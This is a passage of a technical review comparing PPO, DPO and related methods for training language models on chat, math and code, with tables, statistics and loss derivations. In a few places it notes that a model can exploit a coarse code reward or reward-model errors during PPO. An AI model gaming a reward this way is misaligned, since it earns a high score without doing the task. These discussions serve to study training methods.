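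The pilot experiments used HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and the chosen settings were then applied to the other three datasets. PPO's coding lead was under 2 points on both pilot datasets. Its larger leads were on Nectar and StackExchange, where neither method had been tuned. DPO may have done worse there partly because its settings did not transfer, though PPO had no such lead on Chatbot Arena, which was also untuned. The pilot results are the better guide for developers who plan to tune on their own data.

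### Samples and training time

On APPS, DPO-Iter trained for one pass on pairs built from five programs per problem. If PPO generated one new program per problem in each pass, it would have generated up to 16 per problem. Over the 5,000 training problems, that is at most 80,000 tested programs for PPO and 25,000 for DPO-Iter. PPO's later programs also came from a model that had already improved, whereas all of DPO-Iter's came from the model it started with. This comparison doesn't show whether DPO would close the gap with more fresh samples.

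In the Tülu 2.5 experiments, PPO took three days on a 256-size pod, one of Google's clusters of AI chips, and training its reward model took about 10 hours. DPO took 9 hours. The three days may already include the reward model, because Ivison and colleagues elsewhere give 60 hours for the PPO stage. PPO and its reward model therefore took between 70 and 82 hours in total, or eight to nine times as long as DPO. The experiments used pods of two sizes, and the paper doesn't specify which size ran DPO. If DPO ran on the smaller, 128-size pod, the ratio in hardware time would be about twice as large.

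Nearly all of PPO's extra time went into generating answers rather than learning from more text. PPO generated 60,908 answers and used each once, while DPO made three passes over 60,908 pairs, processing about 365,000 answers. Lambert remarks in his slides that generation was very slow without specialised software. If it had been ten times faster, the 60-hour stage would have taken about 9 hours, the same as DPO. The eightfold difference therefore reflects the software of early 2024 more than PPO itself. PPO's memory use is a more lasting problem. Lambert adds that a 70B policy and a 70B reward model barely fitted on a 512-size TPU system.

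Neither study tried to equalise compute. Ivison and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they considered only performance and did not measure how much compute each method used.

### How much of the gap could be noise?

Most results in both studies come from a single training run, and repeated runs of PPO may differ more than repeated runs of DPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and comparing how each run changed the model's weights. On a scale where 1 means the changes point in the same direction, the DPO runs scored above 0.99 and the PPO runs between 0.87 and 0.93. Different weights need not produce different benchmark scores, but a single PPO run represents its method less reliably than a single DPO run.

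Two papers each report different scores for what seems to be the same setup, which gives some measure of the noise. Xu and colleagues report both 12.0% and 12.8% for DPO on APPS at 13B, and this 0.8-point difference is larger than the effect of changing β. Ivison and colleagues give PPO an overall score of 62.2 on UltraFeedback, but their test of batch sizes lists 61.7 for what they call the same setup. With the lower score, PPO's lead over DPO on that dataset would be 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

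Two PPO runs differ by 0.5, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 for a single run. If DPO varies as much, the gap between one PPO run and one DPO run has a standard deviation of about 0.5. PPO's lead of 0.7 is an average over five datasets, and averaging five such gaps lowers the standard deviation to about 0.22, so the lead is about three standard deviations.

The five gaps range from 0.1 to 1.2 points, and their standard deviation is also about 0.5, so run-to-run noise could account for all the variation between datasets, including the difference between a gap of 0.3 on one and 1.2 on another. The paired t-test with p below 0.05 uses this same spread, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 1.3 points for the average lead. PPO was probably better overall, but its lead could be negligible or nearly twice the reported average.

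Two runs give a very unreliable estimate of noise, however. If the true standard deviation were 0.7 points, two runs would score within half a point of each other 38% of the time. The loss of 0.6 points from the larger batch is even less certain, because it comes from one pair of runs. The t-test also cannot detect a fault that all five comparisons share. If the chosen settings suited PPO better than DPO, they would have raised every gap and made the result look more significant.

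### The defence that the labels were equal

Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that PPO trains on additional answers from the model, but reply that both methods use the same amount of labelled data. PPO therefore didn't win because people or GPT-4 had judged more answers for it. Labelled data is also the right thing to hold equal when computing costs much less than obtaining judgements. Xu and colleagues could make a similar point about APPS, where programs from both methods were checked with the same test cases.

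It does not answer an objection about training time. In the time one PPO run takes, a developer could train DPO about eight times with different settings or seeds and keep the best model. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and all of that variation reflects real differences between models, the best of eight would on average be half a point better than a typical run, closing most of the 0.7-point gap. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the variation is benchmark error and no developer can pick the best model perfectly. On APPS at 34B, where the gap was 8.3 points, gains of this size would change little.

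Giving both methods the same labels also doesn't show which part of PPO explains its advantage, because DPO-Iter could use those labels through a reward model. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way of training on reward-model scores and sets a stricter standard for comparing it with PPO, requiring the same reward model, the same prompts and an equal budget of generated answers. Xu and colleagues' comparison of PPO with DPO-Iter on APPS nearly meets this standard, since both methods use the same tests and problems, but the number of generated programs differs. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, DPO uses neither a reward model nor any new answers.

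## Do other controlled comparisons on math and code agree?

Other controlled comparisons mostly agree on math. *VinePPO* (2024) describes four comparisons in which PPO and a DPO variant learned from the same number of sampled solutions. PPO led in three, by 3.7 to 5.2 points, and trailed by 1.1 points in the other. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that an online method, which learns from answers generated during training, beat DPO by 8.9 points on grade-school math problems. But the method was a variant of GRPO rather than PPO, and its lead did not carry over to harder problems. There is much less evidence on code. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO is the better choice, but they did not train a PPO model.

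### Equal numbers of samples on math

*VinePPO* used two base models trained on mathematical text, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Each was fine-tuned separately on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the Tülu 2.5 experiments, and on MATH, which has competition-level problems. In each case, every method then started from the same SFT model and trained on the same questions. A solution earned a reward only if its final answer was correct, so PPO did not need a learned reward model.

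The comparison used DPO-Positive (DPO+ in the paper), the variant that the Bielik team also chose. Unlike standard DPO, DPO+ penalizes the model for making preferred answers less likely, so it is probably harder to beat on tasks where standard DPO tends to damage the model.

Each method used 64 sampled solutions per training question, eight in each of eight passes. Because this number was equal across methods, the experiments meet the stricter standard that Zhang and colleagues set for comparisons with PPO. Neither 2024 study equalised it. The researchers also used held-out problems to pick the best saved version of every model, whereas Xu and colleagues describe doing this only for PPO.

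The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model and dataset | SFT | GRPO | DPO+ | PPO | PPO minus DPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 46.4 | 50.1 | +3.7 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 18.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 78.9 | +4.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 42.8 | +5.2 |

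PPO's average lead is 3.1 points, more than double its average lead on reasoning in the Tülu 2.5 experiments. Most of the gap on CodeContests arose because DPO made the model worse. That can't explain PPO's lead on math, because DPO+ improved on the SFT model in all four comparisons, by 3.7 to 6.1 points.

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 4.5-point lead with the 7B model is about 59 problems. A gap that size is unlikely to come from the choice of test problems alone. The 1.1-point loss on MATH could much more easily be due to chance.

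The comparison matched sampling more closely than tuning. The researchers searched extensively over PPO's settings, including the KL weight and the batch and mini-batch sizes, and adopted techniques from earlier work, including that of Ivison and colleagues. For DPO+, they followed the original implementation and its published settings, so some of the 3.1 points may reflect the difference in tuning.

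### The value model's part in the lead

GRPO also learned from fresh samples, but it did no better than DPO+ when given the same number of samples. It trailed by 1.2 to 1.8 points in three comparisons and led by 0.4 in the other. RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same question, was also sometimes ahead of DPO+ and sometimes behind, always by less than two points. Fresh samples alone were evidently not enough to beat DPO+ here.

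PPO has a value model, which can help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which tokens made a solution succeed or fail. GRPO and RLOO have no value model, so they give every token in a solution the same advantage. Suppose a solution has nine correct steps followed by an arithmetic slip. GRPO makes the nine correct steps less likely along with the slip, because its reward depends only on the final answer. A good value model would predict a high reward up to the ninth step and a low one after the slip, so only the tokens in the slip would receive a large negative advantage.

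PPO's value model was inaccurate, though. The researchers took partial solutions by DeepSeekMath 7B to MATH problems, sampled 256 continuations from each, and treated the share that reached the right answer as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that share, and the value model's accuracy rose to only about 65% over training. It was even worse at ranking, and for most of the run it picked the best of five possible next steps only slightly more often than chance. The usual check on a value model is the share of variance in rewards that it explains. That share was a healthy 0.7 to 0.9, so the check would not have revealed the problem.

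The paper's own method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with direct sampling. At each step $s_t$ of a solution, the language model writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, and their average reward becomes the value estimate. Leaving out a discount factor, the estimate and the resulting advantage are

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

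where $r_t$ is the reward for the step itself, which is zero until the solution ends. Suppose 3 of 9 continuations succeed from some point in a solution. After one more step, 6 of 9 succeed, so that step has an advantage of +0.33. If the following step contains a slip and only 1 of 9 continuations then succeeds, its advantage is −0.56.

Nothing else in PPO changed, so any difference in scores comes from the value estimates. With nine continuations per step, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.9 points over ordinary PPO. The largest gain came on MATH with RhoMath 1.1B, the only comparison that PPO had lost to DPO+. VinePPO scored 23.0% there, against 19.2% for DPO+, and still scored 19.9% with only one continuation per step. PPO therefore probably lost that comparison because its value estimates were bad, not because learning from pairs has an advantage.

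VinePPO used more sampling than DPO+ to get its lead, because it generated extra continuations beyond the 64 solutions per question. These continuations also made each training iteration up to five times slower with the 1.1B model and up to twice as slow with the 7B model. But each update was more useful, so VinePPO reached PPO's best MATH accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger one.

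On chat, Wang and colleagues suspected that the value model was limiting PPO's performance. On math, training with an inaccurate value model still did better than training without one in all four comparisons, though with RhoMath on MATH it beat GRPO by only 0.3 points. Each step of a math solution can be right or wrong, so math may benefit more from judging steps separately. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies differ in tasks, models and tuning.

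### An online method against DPO at 1.5B

Li's paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026. Li implemented 51 training methods in a common codebase, so that differences in implementation would not skew comparisons, and compared eight of them on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The codebase includes PPO, but Li did not include it in this comparison. The method closest to PPO that did well was SGRPO, a variant of GRPO that sampled four answers per problem and had no KL penalty.

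DPO trained on pairs of answers the model had already written for GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, while SGRPO generated its own answers to GSM8K problems as it trained. Both started from the same Instruct model and used the same learning rate and number of epochs. The table also includes SFT, which used the dataset's reference solutions. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and SimPO is a version of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length.

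| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 27.04% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 26.50% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 26.64% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 26.72% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | 26.58% |

At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on the GSM8K test. Each method's score is an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so this gap is less likely to be due to chance in training than the gaps from the single runs in 2024.

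DPO's score is less certain than the standard deviation suggests. Li noticed that supervised runs with different seeds had produced identical models, because the seed never reached the PyTorch component that orders the data. Before the fix, DPO scored 51.2% with every seed. A separate set of five DPO runs averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3. SGRPO led by 6.8 to 8.9 points, depending on which figure is used. Li warns that the same fault probably affects other studies, and any that report no variation between seeds are worth rechecking.

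SFT on the reference solutions, also an offline method, beat DPO by 5.3 points, so SGRPO led the best alternative in the table by 3.6 points. Li also tested 20 variants of DPO at this size, and none was significantly better than standard DPO after correction for the number of tests. DPO-Positive averaged 53.6%, 3.9 points above standard DPO, but with five runs each, Li could not rule out chance. SGRPO scored 4.4 points higher than DPO-Positive.

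That last figure conflicts with *VinePPO*, where GRPO trailed DPO-Positive by 1.8 points on GSM8K with a model of similar size. The sampling budgets may explain the difference. *VinePPO* gave DPO-Positive as many sampled solutions as GRPO, whereas Li kept the number of epochs equal and let SGRPO generate more. At 1.5B, SGRPO took about six times as long to train as SFT.

At 0.5B, SGRPO trailed DPO by 1.5 points. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solves enough problems to learn from its own successes, but the 0.5B model does not. Xu and colleagues saw something similar on much harder tasks, where PPO failed to improve a 7B model but greatly improved a 34B one. If Li's explanation is right, whether online training helps depends on how often the model succeeds at the task before training, and there is no single model size at which it starts to help.

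Two other GRPO variants scored well below DPO at 1.5B. GSPO reached 39.6%, and CISPO collapsed to 5.2%. Li used one learning rate for all the methods, so these failures may reflect poor settings, but they make it hard to attribute SGRPO's result to online training in general. Li nevertheless estimates the effect of choosing an online over an offline method at about 9 points, based only on SGRPO and DPO at a single model size.

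Li ran no online method at 3B or 7B because each online run needed two GPUs. The ranking of the other methods changed completely at 7B. SimPO, the worst offline method at 1.5B, became the best with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%. SFT scored 76.4%, barely above the untrained starting model's 75.8%. Because the rankings changed so much between sizes, we can't predict from SGRPO's lead at 1.5B how it would compare with DPO at 7B.

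### Why the lead vanished on MATH

On MATH, the gap between the best and worst of the five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54. SGRPO led DPO by 0.08 points, or four of the 5,000 test problems. Li writes that the advantage of online reinforcement learning vanishes on competition-level math.

But Li trained all of these models on GSM8K, not MATH, so the MATH scores measure how well training on grade-school problems transfers to competition problems. A score of 26.5% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the spread between the five methods. The simplest explanation is that none of the methods taught the model much that helps with MATH. On three general benchmarks, the trained 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the starting model.

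The training runs were also short. If each micro-batch held one prompt, as the settings suggest, a run covered 1,200 prompts in 150 updates. That is enough to teach a model how to set out an answer to a familiar kind of problem, but not enough to add much new mathematical ability.

Answer format affected some of the GSM8K scores. Li's main measure marks an answer correct only if it is in a fixed format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% on that measure, lower than the untrained 0.5B model, but 62.9% on a measure that also allows other formats. At 1.5B, Li reports a difference of under 1.4 points between the two measures, so answer format probably explains little of SGRPO's lead there.

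*VinePPO* is the better evidence for developers who want to improve competition-level math, because they would train on competition-level problems. It trained the 7B model on MATH itself, and PPO's lead over DPO+ was slightly larger there than on GSM8K.

### The argument that rewards for code are too coarse

Miao and colleagues begin with how earlier teams rewarded code models during PPO, quoting a 2022 rule that gives a program +1 if it passes every test, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Under this rule, reducing a program's syntax errors from twenty to one does not raise its score, so they argue that PPO has little to guide it on hard problems. Writing more detailed rules would take a lot of trial and error, and a model could exploit any flaw in them.

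A model can exploit the quoted rule to some extent. If it goes from writing a program that doesn't compile to writing one that runs but gives wrong answers, it gains 0.7 of the 2 points available, about a third, without solving the problem.

Their alternative is DPO, which does not need such rules. The trained model implies a reward for any program, equal to β times the log-ratio in the DPO loss. This reward can take any value, so it can differ between two programs that a rule scores equally. Miao and colleagues show two pairs of incorrect programs that the rule scores equally, and the implied rewards differ by 1.05 in one pair and 0.74 in the other.

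A finer score is useful only if it tracks quality, and these examples are mixed evidence that it does. In one pair, the task is to check whether the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum. The program with the higher implied reward adds up the digits but returns the opposite of the required answer, while the other never adds them, so the higher score seems reasonable. In the other pair, the task involves reversing a number twice, and the two programs return identical output for every input. One is just written more compactly, but DPO's implied reward still differs by 0.74 between them, so here it reflects wording and not correctness.

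Each training pair contained one program that passed every test and one that did not, so the pairs could not have taught the model to rank wrong programs reliably. The model can only rank two failures by extrapolating from those labels. PPO can extrapolate too, because its value model learns to predict rewards from partial programs and may learn to recognise promising ones.

The results of Xu and colleagues also count against the argument. Their all-or-nothing reward was even coarser, yet PPO clearly beat DPO-Iter on APPS with a 34B model. But PPO did not improve their 7B model, and Miao and colleagues trained only models of about that size. Coarse rewards may well be a serious problem for models that rarely write a correct program.

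### DPO's results on short programs

Miao and colleagues gathered problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the researchers randomly picked one that passed and one that failed, yielding roughly 3,000 pairs. They compared DPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on the passing programs alone. The scores are for a single attempt per problem.

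| Model | MBPP+: start | RFT | DPO | HumanEval+: start | RFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 73.8 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 45.8 | 45.5 | 46.6 | 32.3 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

DPO improved all twelve scores by an average of 2.8 points, counting the original versions of the two benchmarks. The largest gain was 5.5 points on HumanEval+, which is only nine of its 164 problems. No single result is strong evidence, but gains on all twelve scores across three models make it likely that DPO helped.

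RFT was a weak baseline. Miao and colleagues write that it improved the models, though less than DPO did, but in their own results it lowered nine of the twelve scores, left two unchanged and raised one. DPO's advantage over RFT therefore shows little more than that DPO beat the starting model.

The paper has no PPO baseline. It offers a theoretical objection to PPO and separate evidence that DPO can work, but neither shows how PPO would have done with the same 3,000 problems and tests.

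Its results qualify Xu and colleagues' conclusion that DPO usually fails at code generation, since DPO can evidently improve code models on short functions. In their experiments, Code Llama 34B scored zero on CodeContests after DPO, but here DPO improved CodeLlama-Instruct 7B on every benchmark. The two findings are compatible because the benchmarks here are far easier and the preference pairs came from the model's own programs instead of human submissions.

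### Equal tuning on summaries and chat

PPO did considerably worse than DPO in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs and gave each the same tuning budget. For each algorithm, the researchers chose three settings and tried every combination of three values per setting. They object that the Tülu studies explored few settings and few algorithms.

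The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from HH-RLHF, so the results are not direct evidence about math or code. All the models had 2 billion parameters. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answers to those of the SFT model.

| Task and judge | DPO | PPO | GRPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2B judge | 62% | 54% | 65% | −8 |
| HH-RLHF, 2B judge | 67% | 57% | 63% | −10 |
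| Summaries, 7B judge | 69% | 58% | 75% | −11 |
| HH-RLHF, 7B judge | 69% | 59% | 68% | −10 |

These win rates are imprecise despite the thousands of runs, which were used to find good settings. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, a 10-point gap between two win rates would be about two standard errors of the difference. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that their judge was right only 70% of the time.

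The tuning was not equally thorough, even though the number of trials was equal. The PPO grid varied the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, but not the clipping range or the batch size, which Xu and colleagues had found important on code. The temperatures it tried were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, all above the 0.7 that Ivison and colleagues had used.

Spangher and colleagues also used a nonstandard version of DPO, collecting new preferences during training, which makes their method closer to DPO-Iter than to training on a fixed dataset. The win rates therefore don't conflict with the finding that PPO beats offline DPO. They show that PPO doesn't always beat DPO when DPO also gets fresh samples, at least for small models on these tasks. GRPO's good results suggest that the problem was this PPO setup rather than reinforcement learning in general.

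### What open recipes use

The Tülu team kept DPO in its next recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), using it to train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, with new work on the preference data and settings. The team also ran a matched comparison with PPO, training a reward model on one of its DPO preference mixes and using the same prompts for both methods. The DPO stage took 10 hours on 8 H100 GPUs for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 for the 70B model. A team that tests many mixes and learning rates has good reason to prefer a method that trains quickly, so its choice of DPO is weak evidence about which method scores higher.

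Open tools feature online reinforcement learning prominently for math and other tasks with checkable answers. Li credits DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, with showing that reinforcement learning alone can bring out sophisticated reasoning. The documentation for verl, an open training library, includes GSM8K baselines for PPO, GRPO and RLOO. On the same 7B chat model from DeepSeek, PPO reached 70.5% and GRPO 71.4%, a difference too small to favour either. Mixtral 8x22B reached 92.3% with RLOO, against 83.7% for the released Instruct model.

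Methods related to DPO still appear in this work. The same list includes a score of 92% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct trained with SPIN, a self-play method that Li classifies as a hybrid of online and preference training. These baselines come from different models and setups, so they don't show which method is best.

The table below gives the gaps from the studies in this section. A positive gap favours PPO or the GRPO variant.

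| Study | Task and model | Comparison | Gap in points | Supports the 2024 finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VinePPO* | GSM8K, 1.1B and 7B | PPO and DPO+ | +3.7 and +4.5 | Yes |
| *VinePPO* | MATH, 7B | PPO and DPO+ | +5.2 | Yes |
| *VinePPO* | MATH, 1.1B | PPO and DPO+ | −1.1 | No, but the gap is small |
| Li | GSM8K, 1.5B | GRPO variant and DPO | +8.9 | Indirectly, without PPO |
| Li | GSM8K, 0.5B | GRPO variant and DPO | −1.5 | No, and without PPO |
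| Li | MATH after GSM8K training, 1.5B | GRPO variant and DPO | +0.08 | Tests transfer only |
| Miao and colleagues | Short Python programs, about 7B | DPO and RFT | No PPO run | No evidence either way |
| Spangher and colleagues | Summaries and chat, 2B | PPO and online DPO | −8 to −11 | No, but not math or code |

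## Why would DPO fall behind when trained on a fixed dataset?

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the training pairs, so it can fall while probability moves to other answers, some of them wrong. Several experiments have confirmed this shift, and it can reduce accuracy on math. One 70B model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 61.8% to 73.1% when the loss included a term that keeps the probability of preferred solutions high. The theory is less settled. A theorem by Xu and colleagues depends on the reference model giving an answer a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not do. Two later analyses attribute the gap to limits on what a model can represent, and one also describes conditions under which DPO should win.

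### A theorem about possible solutions

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies PPO cannot reach do too. The theorem assumes that the reward model fits the preference pairs as well as any reward function could, and that PPO then finds the exact optimum of the shared objective.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. DPO's formula recovers a reward $r$ from PPO's best policy for $r$, apart from a term that is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels, so if $r$ minimises the reward-model loss, that policy minimises the DPO loss. This means DPO offers no protection against errors in a reward model that fits the pairs perfectly. If PPO can exploit such an error, the resulting policy is also a solution for DPO.

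A counterexample with three possible answers and a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second, proves the other half.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained policy gives the first two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

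$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, however small $a$ is. The policy in the second row is therefore a perfect solution, although 90% of its output is an answer that appears in no pair and has zero probability under the reference model. PPO cannot reach this policy because its best policy only rescales the reference probabilities, which leaves the probability of that answer at zero.

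### Where the counterexample breaks down

A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which gives every possible answer a probability above zero. The second half of the theorem depends on a probability of zero, so it fails for language models. When all probabilities are above zero, any policy that minimises the DPO loss defines a reward that also minimises the reward-model loss. That reward is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. PPO would arrive at the same policy if the reward model happened to learn that reward.

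Suppose the reference model gives the third answer a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. With β at 0.1, PPO would also make the third answer nine times as likely as the first if the reward model scored it 0.84 points higher. A single preference pair comparing the other two answers doesn't rule out such a score.

The theorem also doesn't determine which solution training would find. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. The DPO gradient raises the preferred answer's logit, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, and doesn't change the third. Starting from the reference above, moving both logits by 3 takes the preferred answer to 99.7% and the third from 0.1% to 0.01%, so DPO would reach the same solution as PPO.

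In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise a similar doubt about a related counterexample from Song and colleagues (2024). In that counterexample, a policy far from the reference has an implied reward close to the true one, and Gopalan and colleagues find it unclear whether DPO could output that policy.

Xu and colleagues ran a small test of whether training drifts towards unseen answers. It had eight prompts and eight answers, with one correct answer per prompt, and randomly created pairs that covered only some of the answers. The policy was a small neural network, so an update for one answer could also change the probabilities of others. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely and learned the correct policy. This shows that drift can happen without any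 zero probabilities, although the increase was much smaller than a jump from 0 to 0.9.

The reward model in this test also overrated some unseen answers, and Xu and colleagues credit the explicit KL penalty with keeping PPO from producing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DPO loss is derived from an objective with the same penalty. At the exact optimum, PPO's policy would reflect the reward model's errors, just as DPO's reflects its own. PPO may have avoided these answers because the reward model's errors were smaller than DPO's, or because training stopped short of the optimum.

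### Moving the reference model closer to the data

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the reference model in an experiment on APPS with Code Llama 13B. The scores are average pass@5.

| Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

With the pretrained model as the reference, DPO solved about 12 of the 5,000 test problems and PPO about 690. When the reference was instead the SFT model, which is more likely to write programs like those in the pairs, DPO solved more than 600 additional problems and PPO about 65.

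DPO made the model worse in the first case. The pretrained model averages 8.5% with a few worked examples in its prompt, though it may do worse without them. PPO raised the pretrained model's score above the 12.7% that SFT alone achieves. Even with the better reference, DPO only matched the SFT model.

DPO might depend so heavily on the reference partly because the pairs may consist of programs the model would hardly ever write. A 200-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. If training makes this program a thousand times more likely and an incorrect one a thousand times less likely, the DPO loss at a β of 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.22, but the model will still practically never write either. The DPO loss does nothing to preserve the quality of the programs the model does write, which lie outside the pairs, whereas PPO tests those programs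 during training.

The experiment isn't a pure test of fixed data. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues report an average for "DPO" at 13B that equals the one for DPO-Iter, so the pairs here probably also combined the model's own programs with human solutions. But their safety experiments showed the same pattern. A closer reference model raised DPO's share of safe answers by 16 points and hardly raised PPO's.

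Narrow data also hurt PPO. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one subset of HH-RLHF, PPO's evaluation reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO lost more in absolute terms, but the SFT model scored 0.532, so PPO kept over a third of its gain over SFT while DPO kept about a seventh.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, the DPO loss fell even when the preferred answer became about seven times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when preferred answers become less likely on average even as the loss falls. The paper considers this benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

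They produced both kinds by training on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

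The explanation lies in how a model represents words. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and the logit of each possible next token is the product of this vector and the token's own vector. Training on a pair pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Any other token whose vector points the same way gains too:

$$\text{change in the logit of } z\ \propto\ \big\langle W_z,\ W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

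In an invented one-dimensional example, "Yes" has the value 1, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2. "No" minus "Never" is 1, so training increases the hidden embedding. An increase of 2 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 2 and 4. If the three words start with probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%, they end at 86%, 13% and 0.1%. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually outputs "Yes". The simplest model above didn't have this side effect because its answers shared no vectors.

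For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the sums of the hidden embeddings $h$ over the tokens of each answer:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. In experiments that trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the preferred answers lost more probability when the group's score was higher. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the effect.

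Displacement can also happen when the pairs come from the model itself. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the share of prompts that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When the pairs came from various other models and were labelled by people, the preferred answers became more likely and refusals did not drop. An old dataset with clearly different answers can therefore be safer than fresh pairs of similar ones, which means that displacement is a separate problem from the model's distance from the data.

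DPO often works well for general chat training, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. It is probably more harmful in code and math. A chat answer that becomes less likely can be replaced by a paraphrase, but most small changes to a correct program break it. If each token of a 200-token program has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the whole program is correct 82% of the time. At 99% per token, that falls to 13%. A shift too small to notice in conversation could therefore break a model's programs, which may have happened when DPO scored zero on CodeContests.

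### Adding a term that keeps good solutions likely

Results on math support this explanation. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. To the DPO loss they added the negative log-likelihood of the preferred solution, divided by its length in tokens:

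$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The extra term is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged per token, with its weight α set to 1. Suppose two models have the same DPO loss of 0.31, but the first gives a ten-token preferred answer a log-probability of −9 and the second gives it −14. With the extra term, the loss is 1.21 for the first and 1.71 for the second, so training now favours the model that gives the preferred answer a higher probability.

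The table gives test accuracy after one round of training. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, usually with four options. On each benchmark, the two DPO runs and the run with the extra term used the same pairs.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
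| DPO after that SFT | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

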